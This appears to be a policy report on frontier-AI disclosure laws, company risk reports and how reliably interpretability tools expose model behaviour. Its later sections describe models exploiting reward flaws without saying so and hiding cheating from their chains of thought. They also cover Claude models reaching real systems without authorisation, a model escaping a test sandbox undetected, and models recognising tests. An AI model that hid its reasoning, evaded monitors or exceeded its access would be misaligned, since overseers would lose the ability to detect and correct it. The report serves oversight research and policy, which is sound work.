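Employers could avoid New York City's hiring law by deciding that their software fell outside it. Frontier developers can do this less easily, because the laws written for them cover a few very large, well-known companies. These companies have published a great deal, some of it unflattering, but they mostly write their own standards, and the public rarely sees the evidence behind their conclusions.

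### Five sets of rules

Three American states have frontier AI laws, and a bill is before Congress. The EU has a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with its AI Act. The laws, the bill and the code all centre on a safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, such as an attack that kills many people.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What developers publish | Who checks it | Penalty |
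|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A framework, and a report with each new model | No outside audit; developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027 | A framework | A new state office; outside audits are optional | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
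| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; framework and audit duties begin in 2028 | A framework | An outside auditor, every year | Civil penalties |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; fines under the AI Act possible since August 2026 | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | The EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators with some exceptions | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
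| Federal FRONTIER Act | A bill that Congress has not passed | A framework | An outside auditor every year, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Includes loss of a verifier's licence |

According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, the state laws mostly resemble what companies were already doing. More demanding proposals failed. It is therefore hard to credit the laws with much of what developers now publish. Anthropic, for example, released a pilot risk report in 2025, before any of the state laws applied.

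Outside checks were especially contentious. New York's legislators dropped them from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and California's legislators added them to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them from the final text. In Illinois, industry groups argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed methods. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights responds that delaying the audit requirement until 2028 leaves time to develop both. Agreed methods would help, though auditors in Gujarat had such methods and still fabricated their readings.

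The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require more extensive checks. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor each year to check that it followed its own framework. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix.

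That would give verifiers a reason to report bad news, which Gujarat's auditors lacked under the usual system. But the bill defines adequate protection as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody knows how to measure that, so it would be hard to prove a lenient verifier wrong before a disaster.

The bill would stop companies from avoiding its requirements in some ways. A company could not escape by splitting itself up, because its affiliates' revenue and spending would count too. It also could not stay under the computing threshold of 10^26 operations by training a model in stages, because later training would count towards the total. However, officials could only raise the threshold, so if training methods keep getting more efficient, a developer may eventually be able to build a dangerous model below it.

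SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Under both SB 53 and the federal bill, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test meant to provoke it. An interpretability interface would be meant to reveal much the same kind of deception. But a developer can report only the deception it detects, so one with poor monitoring would have a cleaner record than one that monitored carefully.

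### What the frameworks promise

SB 53 can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but sets few standards for what the framework must promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise a developer to promise little. The same incentive makes companies' risk warnings vague. The NYU Stern Center found that several developers' frameworks contained vague commitments, such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could check.

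Anthropic has a voluntary safety policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework" that it wrote for the new laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange about them between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin objected that the compliance framework was weaker than the voluntary policy and contained no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

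Companies would publish fewer promises if every one could lead to a fine. Having a separate legal document lets Anthropic keep a more ambitious voluntary policy. But Anthropic can change the voluntary policy whenever it likes, and readers may not realise how little of it is binding. Calvin complained that its third version had already abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control.

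In the best-known allegation that a company broke SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring protection against deception and sabotage by any such model. OpenAI told *Fortune* it was confident it had complied. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

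OpenAI may have intended this reading all along, but the company wrote the rule, tested the model and then explained what the rule meant after someone accused it of a violation. A developer could try to avoid this kind of dispute by writing a clearer framework, but also by writing a vaguer one.

### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney each scored 14 and disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

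The 18-point fall probably exaggerates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and scored four companies (xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba) for the first time. But the newcomers cannot explain the whole fall. The 13 scores add up to about 520. Subtracting 28 points for xAI and Midjourney leaves 492, so the other nine companies would have averaged about 55 even if DeepSeek and Alibaba had both scored zero. The rest of the fall could come from the stricter indicators, companies leaving the index, or real secrecy.

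Participation is a simpler sign of how willing companies are to disclose. All 14 companies in the 2024 index submitted their own transparency reports. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that only seven of 13 did so in 2025, so the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information. Those six included Anthropic and Mistral, which had both submitted reports in 2024. However, the 2024 index included only companies that had agreed to take part, so its average score likely made companies look more transparent than they were.

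The scores came out just before SB 53 took effect, so they are useful as a baseline but don't measure the effect of the state laws. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies like these want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one.

### Training-data summaries

Companies were especially secretive about their training data, which is the subject of another California law, AB 2013. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. The summary must cover things like where the data came from, roughly how much they used, whether it included copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The law is the closest existing test of an interpretability mandate, because it also requires companies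 to describe something outsiders can't see by using the product.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps in laws like this. Its co-authors include Daniel Ho, who studied restaurant grades, and two of the researchers behind the transparency index.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. Under AB 2013, a novelist can learn that a model's training data included copyrighted books, but not whether hers was among them. To find that out, she would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a service for checking whether a particular document was in the training data. Even that would work poorly for a short or common passage, which might have come from many places.

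The enforcement gap is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone can verify. A novelist could check whether a model was trained on her book by asking it to recite the text, but failure would prove nothing, because a model can memorise a text without reproducing it on request. Questioning a model also can't establish whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the workers who labelled it earned. Shen and colleagues expect that complaints from those workers, or from companies that sell data, may be needed to expose false statements. They compare this to America's weak enforcement of nutrition labels, although food inspectors can at least buy the product and test it. AB 2013 also names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty of its own.

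A developer's list of training datasets can include data that the developer didn't use or leave out data that it did. If researchers have samples of the listed data, they can look for false entries by checking whether the model predicts those samples better than similar text from outside the training data. Omissions are much harder to find because researchers don't know what to test for. An interpretability readout has the same weakness. An auditor may be able to confirm that each concept it shows affected the answer without discovering that it left out the most important one.

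The impact gap is the difference between disclosing information and changing anything. A summary might be complete and accurate without changing the developer's practices or the public's understanding. Shen and colleagues note that even the transparency index does not explain what each of its data indicators is supposed to achieve.

The summaries that the largest developers posted are mostly lists of categories. OpenAI's lists public internet data, data from its partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers, much as its system cards do. Anthropic's is somewhat longer and includes data from paid contractors and AI-generated text. These descriptions are probably accurate, but they would fit most of the companies' competitors, and the novelist would learn almost nothing from them. The law encouraged this boilerplate by requiring a high-level summary. xAI objected even to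 this much disclosure and sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

Lawmakers could close the specification gap by requiring more, such as access to the data itself. Shen and colleagues also suggest developing techniques that let outsiders verify a claim without seeing all the evidence for it. An interpretability rule would need such techniques if developers successfully argued that their readouts revealed too much to rivals.

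### Failures that Anthropic disclosed

Some disclosures have been more substantial. In August 2026 Anthropic published the 186-page public version of its second *Risk Report* (2026). In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to catch attempts to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document.

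In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists several other admissions. Anthropic had run unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources. It had also put models' chains of thought under quite a lot of grading pressure, meaning that training could reward or penalise what the models wrote there. This can teach a model to hide its reasoning, so anyone who relies on those chains of thought has a reason to trust them less. An outsider could not have discovered the grading pressure by reading the chains of thought. It is among the most useful things a developer could disclose about an interpretability interface, and no law required Anthropic to publish it.

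Outside scrutiny has also improved what Anthropic reports. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of frontier models, it found a set that the search had missed.

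Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no others as serious. Its first count was wrong because it had searched poorly, not because it was hiding anything, and it might never have found the mistake if it hadn't been preparing evidence for someone else.

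### Public reports and private evidence

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reporting since the 2025 pilot. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared the public draft with the full one and judged the redactions justified on balance. Its questions also helped Anthropic discover that staff had miscommunicated about training methods that might make chains of thought harder to monitor.

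The redactions mattered more in the August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version for their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

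The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After seeing them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could therefore have overestimated the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a description of what a monitor misses could help a person or a model evade it. A regulator that relied on public documents would face this problem with any interpretability interface, because the interface's failures would be both the most informative cases and the most sensitive. Confidential access would let the regulator see those cases, but the public would benefit only if the regulator could also say, as METR did, that the private evidence had changed its view.

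Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. The company removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. Akinai (2026) reported on the Japanese news site *Nihon Jiji Shimbun* that six METR staff now have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication of their risk analysis but kept the right to redact non-public information.

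Anthropic made extensive use of its right to redact in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

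More access therefore made the reviewer better informed but left the public little chance to check its reasoning. METR's terms did, however, let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Reviews can also be published without heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of AI agents inside their companies, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

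### Gaming or uncertainty?

METR and Anthropic have also disagreed about automated research, though neither could be sure. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

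Anthropic's best tests of these abilities no longer helped much, because its models had reached the top of the scale. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. When the evidence is this unclear, a company can sincerely believe that its model is below a threshold, or it can pick the interpretation that suits it, and a single decision won't show which happened. A series of close decisions that all favored the company would be more suspicious.

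Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous report. A developer may have good reason to do this when the old tests stop working, but it makes successive reports hard to compare. A regulator could ask for results against both the old and new thresholds, much as researchers in Chile judged every year's foods by the same final limits.

None of these cases proves gaming in the strict sense. The vague frameworks and the training-data summaries comply minimally with laws that require little. The allegation against OpenAI comes closer, but it depends on what an ambiguous sentence meant. Leaving out the monitoring examples made Anthropic's safeguards look better than they were, whatever the reason. But Anthropic gave those same examples to METR and let it publish an unfavourable conclusion, so it probably was not trying to hide them.

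## How accurately interpretability tools report what a model does

METR's reviewers saw Anthropic's private evidence and still could not be sure what it meant. A required interface would help them only if its readouts accurately reflected what the model does. Researchers have tested four candidates: chains of thought, probes, sparse decompositions and concept layers. All the tests are indirect, as with credit explanations, but they are necessary because a readout can be made to look acceptable while the model's behaviour stays the same, as Huang and Hooker found with insurance-pricing models.

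### Chains of thought

A language model writes its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. The reasoning can therefore affect the answer, but it may not.

Davies and Bearman describe three ways readable text can be unfaithful. First, a model may settle on an answer as soon as it reads the question, then write a justification. To detect this, researchers add something to the question that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions it. Second, a model may need the extra computation that comes with writing, but not the words themselves. In that case, researchers can delete or alter parts of the text without making the answer worse. Third, the exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader would miss, in which case the model does worse when its text is paraphrased. No leading developer reports tests for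 all three.

The best-known test of the first problem is an Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

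In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

These results are less damning than they look, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (Deng et al.) made this point later in 2025. When a hint took several steps to work out, the models nearly always wrote the steps down. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence about a complicated cyberattack than about whether an applicant's name influenced a hiring decision, an influence that requires no step-by-step reasoning.

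*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that a model's written reasoning can mislead even when the model needs it to do the task. The study covered only harmless behaviour in models with at most 31 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the result may not hold for dangerous behaviour in frontier models. Its scoring method would also give a perfect score to a model that named every possible influence, much as a company can list every possible risk in its risk warnings.

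Readability is easier to measure than faithfulness. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores a model's written reasoning on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). It treats faithfulness as a separate question, so a false account could score well on both measures if it were clear and complete. A model's reasoning may also be hard to follow. In a report on some misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' original reasoning.

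Training can also make a chain of thought less faithful. Google DeepMind measured this effect in a small training run that put pressure on the chain of thought, according to figures from the Gemini 4 Argon safety document quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26 percent, while words about cheating became 61 percent less frequent. In a similar run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. The comparison makes it fairly clear that the pressure caused the change, though one small run can't establish how large the effect would be in a production model.

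Developers can't remove this pressure just by leaving the chain of thought out of the scoring. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parameters often produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to give nicer answers may also make its reasoning look nicer.

### Probes

A probe ignores what the model writes and looks at its internal state, *h*, a list of thousands of numbers that the network computes at each step. The probe turns this list into a score between 0 and 1:

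score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. Suppose *h* has three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (1, 0.5, −2) and *b* is 0.3. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Adding *b* gives 0.8, which the sigmoid converts to 0.69. A monitor that uses the probe to detect deception might raise an alarm at any score above 0.6.

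Researchers find the weights by collecting states from cases they have already labelled, such as honest and dishonest answers, and adjusting *w* and *b* until the scores match the labels. Running the probe afterwards takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes *h* anyway.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such a probe on Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). When they set the probe to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses in their test scenarios. They still considered it too weak to be a robust defence. One difficulty is that researchers must decide which training examples count as deception, and a probe trained on staged lies may miss other kinds.

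A high score on labelled examples doesn't prove that a probe is faithful. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave words random labels and found that sufficiently flexible probes could learn those too. A probe may therefore score well because of its own training rather than because of how the model organises information. Simple probes like the one above are less prone to this.

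A model may also hold information that it doesn't use. To check for this, researchers can erase the information from *h* and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) and found that how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model relied on it. Likewise, a probe could clearly detect an applicant's sex in a lender's model without showing whether the model used it.

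Probes can also fail when the kind of input changes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers found that probes that worked on short inputs did much worse on long ones. New designs helped, but a regulator would want the probes tested on inputs like those customers send.

### Sparse decompositions

A probe answers one question that someone thought to ask. A sparse decomposition tries to list everything in the internal state, by splitting it into features:

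h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ + r

Each *d* is a fixed pattern that stands for one feature, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is present. The remainder, *r*, is what the features don't explain. A second network learns the patterns as it is trained to rebuild *h* from as few of them as possible. Researchers call the decomposition sparse because few features are active at once, perhaps a few hundred out of millions. A person or, more usually, another language model then names each feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly.

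A readout might show the feature "Golden Gate Bridge" active at strength 3.0 and "tourism" at 1.2. It can be inaccurate because the listed features leave out something important or because one of them is mislabeled.

The part of a model's internal state that these tools leave unexplained can be large. When Anthropic decomposed states from Claude 3 Sonnet into features, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), up to 35 percent of the variation went unexplained. Such percentages are hard to interpret, because the missing part could be noise or could have decided the model's answer. A more informative test is to put the state rebuilt from the features back into the model and measure how well the model performs. When OpenAI did this with GPT-4 and 16 million features, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the altered model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the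 computing power.

Interpretability tools are most likely to miss rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Anthropic found features for only about 60 percent of them, mostly the ones that appear more often in the training data. A regulator would probably care most about behaviour that seldom occurs, and the features for it might be missing too.

Researchers can check a feature's name by strengthening the feature and watching how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model started to claim that it was the bridge, which is good evidence that the name was right. Researchers check few of the millions of features this way, and the automated scores they use for the rest can be misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) decomposed networks with random weights,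 which had learned nothing, and found automated scores similar to those for trained networks.

Decompositions have nonetheless uncovered things that a model's own account left out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. This tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

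Decompositions have mostly failed to beat probes at detecting a known problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage from using features. Google DeepMind reported the same year that probes based on features were worse than ordinary ones at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and it lowered the priority of this line of research. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum judged that interpretability methods did not yet provide as much insight as the chain of thought.

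### Concept layers

Developers can build a network that must compute its answer from a layer of named concepts, instead of trying to explain a finished network. A model that identifies birds, for example, would first score the photograph for "yellow breast", "hooked beak" and so on, and then choose a species from those scores alone. In principle, this design ensures that the scores accurately show what the model based its choice on.

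Koh and colleagues introduced the modern version in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). On a standard set of bird photographs, an ordinary network misidentified 17.5 percent of images. Concept models misidentified about 24 percent when the researchers trained the concepts separately from the final choice of species, and 19.9 percent when they trained both together. But on knee X-rays, the concept models did slightly better than the ordinary one, so the effect on accuracy depends on whether the chosen concepts suit the task.

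Concept scores can carry information beyond their labels. Suppose the model scores one yellow-breasted species 0.91 for "yellow breast" and another 0.97. A person would read both scores as "yes", but the second stage of the model can use the difference to tell the species apart. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards any difference that improves the answer. The extra information may explain some of the accuracy that Koh and colleagues gained by training both stages together.

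Mahinpei and colleagues showed how far this leakage can go in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. For any other digit, both concepts are absent, which gives no information about whether it is odd. The model still did much better than chance on those digits.

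A regulator could test for leakage by rounding every concept score to 0 or 1. If accuracy falls sharply, the model was relying on information that the labels don't describe. The regulator could also correct a concept score by hand and check that the answer changes as it should. Developers could require rounded scores from the start, but would probably lose some accuracy.

### Models built to be readable

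The bird model had to choose among 200 species, while a chatbot must be able to write about almost anything. Recent attempts to build readable language models suggest that the loss in performance varies enormously.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) applied concept layers to text. On tasks such as classifying reviews as positive or negative, the interpretable models were about as accurate as ordinary ones. This fits Rudin's view that simple decisions don't need a black box.

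In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers instead forced nearly all the connections in a small language model to zero, which left circuits simple enough to trace by hand. One circuit decided whether to close quoted text in a computer program with a single or a double quotation mark. To test whether they had found the real mechanism, the researchers disabled everything outside the circuit and checked that the model could still do the task, then disabled the circuit and checked that the model no longer could. This is about as strong as faithfulness tests get. But the readable models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and even the best were far less capable than frontier models.

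Steerling-8B, released by the start-up Guide Labs in February 2026, is much closer to a practical chatbot. It has 8 billion parameters and routes its predictions through about 33,000 concepts that people defined in advance and roughly 100,000 more that it found during training. Guide Labs said the model had about 90 percent of the ability of comparable models, but it was also trained on less data, so the gap can't be attributed to the readable design alone. About 84 percent of the contribution to each prediction came through the concepts. Steerling still has some of the weaknesses of a sparse decomposition, because the other 16 percent bypassed the concepts and people still have to name the ones the model found.

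Losing a tenth of a model's ability might be acceptable for a bank's customer-service chatbot. A frontier developer would find that loss hard to accept, because a much smaller gap can separate the leading model from its rivals.

### Right 99 percent of the time

Any of these readouts could have an excellent average score and still fail when it matters. Suppose a coding agent completes 100,000 tasks and fakes a test result in 500 of them. A readout is supposed to show whether each result is genuine. These numbers are invented:

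| | Tasks | Readout right | Readout wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine results | 99,500 | 98,900 | 600 |
| Faked results | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| All tasks | 100,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 |

The readout is right in 99 percent of cases but misses 80 percent of the fakes. It also wrongly flags the agent as faking 600 times, so only one in seven of its alarms is correct. A readout that always showed "genuine" would be right in 99.5 percent of cases but catch none of the fakes.

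OpenAI's *Monitoring monitorability* avoids this problem by multiplying the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of good cases that it clears. The invented readout catches 20% of the fakes and clears 99.4% of the genuine results, so it scores 0.2 × 0.994, or about 0.2 out of 1. The readout that always shows "genuine" scores zero.

Now suppose a probe caught 95 percent of the fakes and gave false alarms on 1 percent of genuine results, roughly the lower end of what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues achieved for deception. It would catch 475 fakes and raise 995 false alarms. Its overall accuracy would also be 99 percent, but its score on OpenAI's measure would be 0.94. The two readouts would equally satisfy a law that required "99 percent accuracy". Even with the probe, someone would have to investigate about three alarms for every fake it caught.

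Random checks would be slow to reveal the difference, because an auditor who examined 1,000 of these tasks would expect to find only five fakes, too few to estimate how many the readout misses. The auditor would need to collect bad cases deliberately or plant some, as in the approval tests for on-board diagnostics. However, a readout may detect planted cases more easily than those that arise in use.

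### Chains of thought are getting harder to monitor

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before their release. In May 2026 it published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with experts to describe how oversight might weaken. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are now weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

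凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an AISI test of how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. AISI measured difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. As models solve harder problems this way, less of their reasoning has to appear in their chain of thought.

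Some of that jump may not be real. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a warning in Astra's system card that AISI's estimate at the time of release might be too high, because the test questions could have been in the model's training data. Such contamination would also make the later figure less reliable, unless AISI had changed the questions.

AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Researchers call this ability controllability, and it has risen quickly in OpenAI's models. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described tests of 13 models with instructions such as using only lower-case letters in their reasoning. No model succeeded more than 15.4 percent of the time. Astra's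 system card, published six months later, compared chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7 percent of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and Astra in 60.9 percent.

The trend is not the same everywhere. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for length. But Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro already had more control than any current model, and that nobody knew because the test did not exist when that model was released. Controllability measures what a model can do on request, and AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

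In a separate AISI test, researchers told models to escape a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor watched only their actions. With the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the figures show what the model could do under unusual conditions rather than what customers should expect. Still, they suggest that a regulator who lost access to the chain of thought could not rely on watching actions alone.

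In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release evaluation, Mythos 5.2 also considered whether it was being tested. Like a car's laboratory fuel rating, a faithfulness score from such a test may not hold in ordinary use.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied what changes a model's controllability and its ability to reason without writing as developers build it. Reasoning without writing improved as the model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 is like choosing among eight equally likely words. Lowering perplexity is a central aim of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Some changes to a model's design also improved reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training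 on text from other models could increase controllability.

Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. The blogger draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, and wants every frontier developer to publish its own figures. If the link holds, banning looped designs would slow the decline in monitorability but not stop it, because ordinary progress in pretraining also makes chains of thought harder to monitor.

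It is less clear how much of Astra's decline came from ordinary progress. OpenAI attributes it to greater intelligence, not to looping or direct pressure on the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop was too large for greater intelligence to explain, and notes that OpenAI's findings on reinforcement learning have changed. In March, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning cut one small model's controllability more than tenfold. Both findings could be true of different models and training methods, but the reversal is a reason not to extrapolate from either.

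Developers may also be able to train models so that their chains of thought are easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that did this, including in models whose monitorability had already declined, and links the gains to better faithfulness. The method's developers have not established whether the gains last through further training or as models get better at reasoning without writing it out. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of OpenAI's test datasets and the code for its scoring measure in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), so outsiders can now run some of the relevant tests. However, developers can also train their models on those tests.

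## What the regimes have in common and what they predict for AI developers

A developer that trained its models on a published monitorability test would be doing what car makers did when they tuned their engines to the European driving cycle. Other disclosure rules worked better, and comparing the regimes gives some idea why.

| Regime | Who measures | Who acts on the result | Threshold or scale | Independent check | Penalty | Gaming observed | Net effect |
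|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's food warnings | Food companies | Shoppers, schools | Threshold | Anyone can test a packet | Warning sign, lost sales, advertising ban | Sweeteners in place of sugar | Sugar per dollar spent fell 9% |
| US trans-fat labels | Food companies | Shoppers | Threshold (under 0.5 g prints as 0) | Few official tests | Rare court orders | Trans fat hidden by rounding | Large fall, but the label's share is unknown |
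| Restaurant grades | Public inspectors | Diners | Thresholds | The inspection itself | Lost customers, fines | Clean-ups before visits, lenient scoring | More revenue for A restaurants, no reliable sign of less illness |
| Company risk warnings | Companies | Investors, courts | Prose | None | Shareholder lawsuits | Boilerplate, fewer negative words | Some useful news, hard to find |
| Toxic-release reports | Factories, often by estimate | Press, investors, managers | Scale | Rare | Mostly for not filing | Reclassified waste, unlisted substitutes | Reported releases fell 37% in five years, for several reasons |
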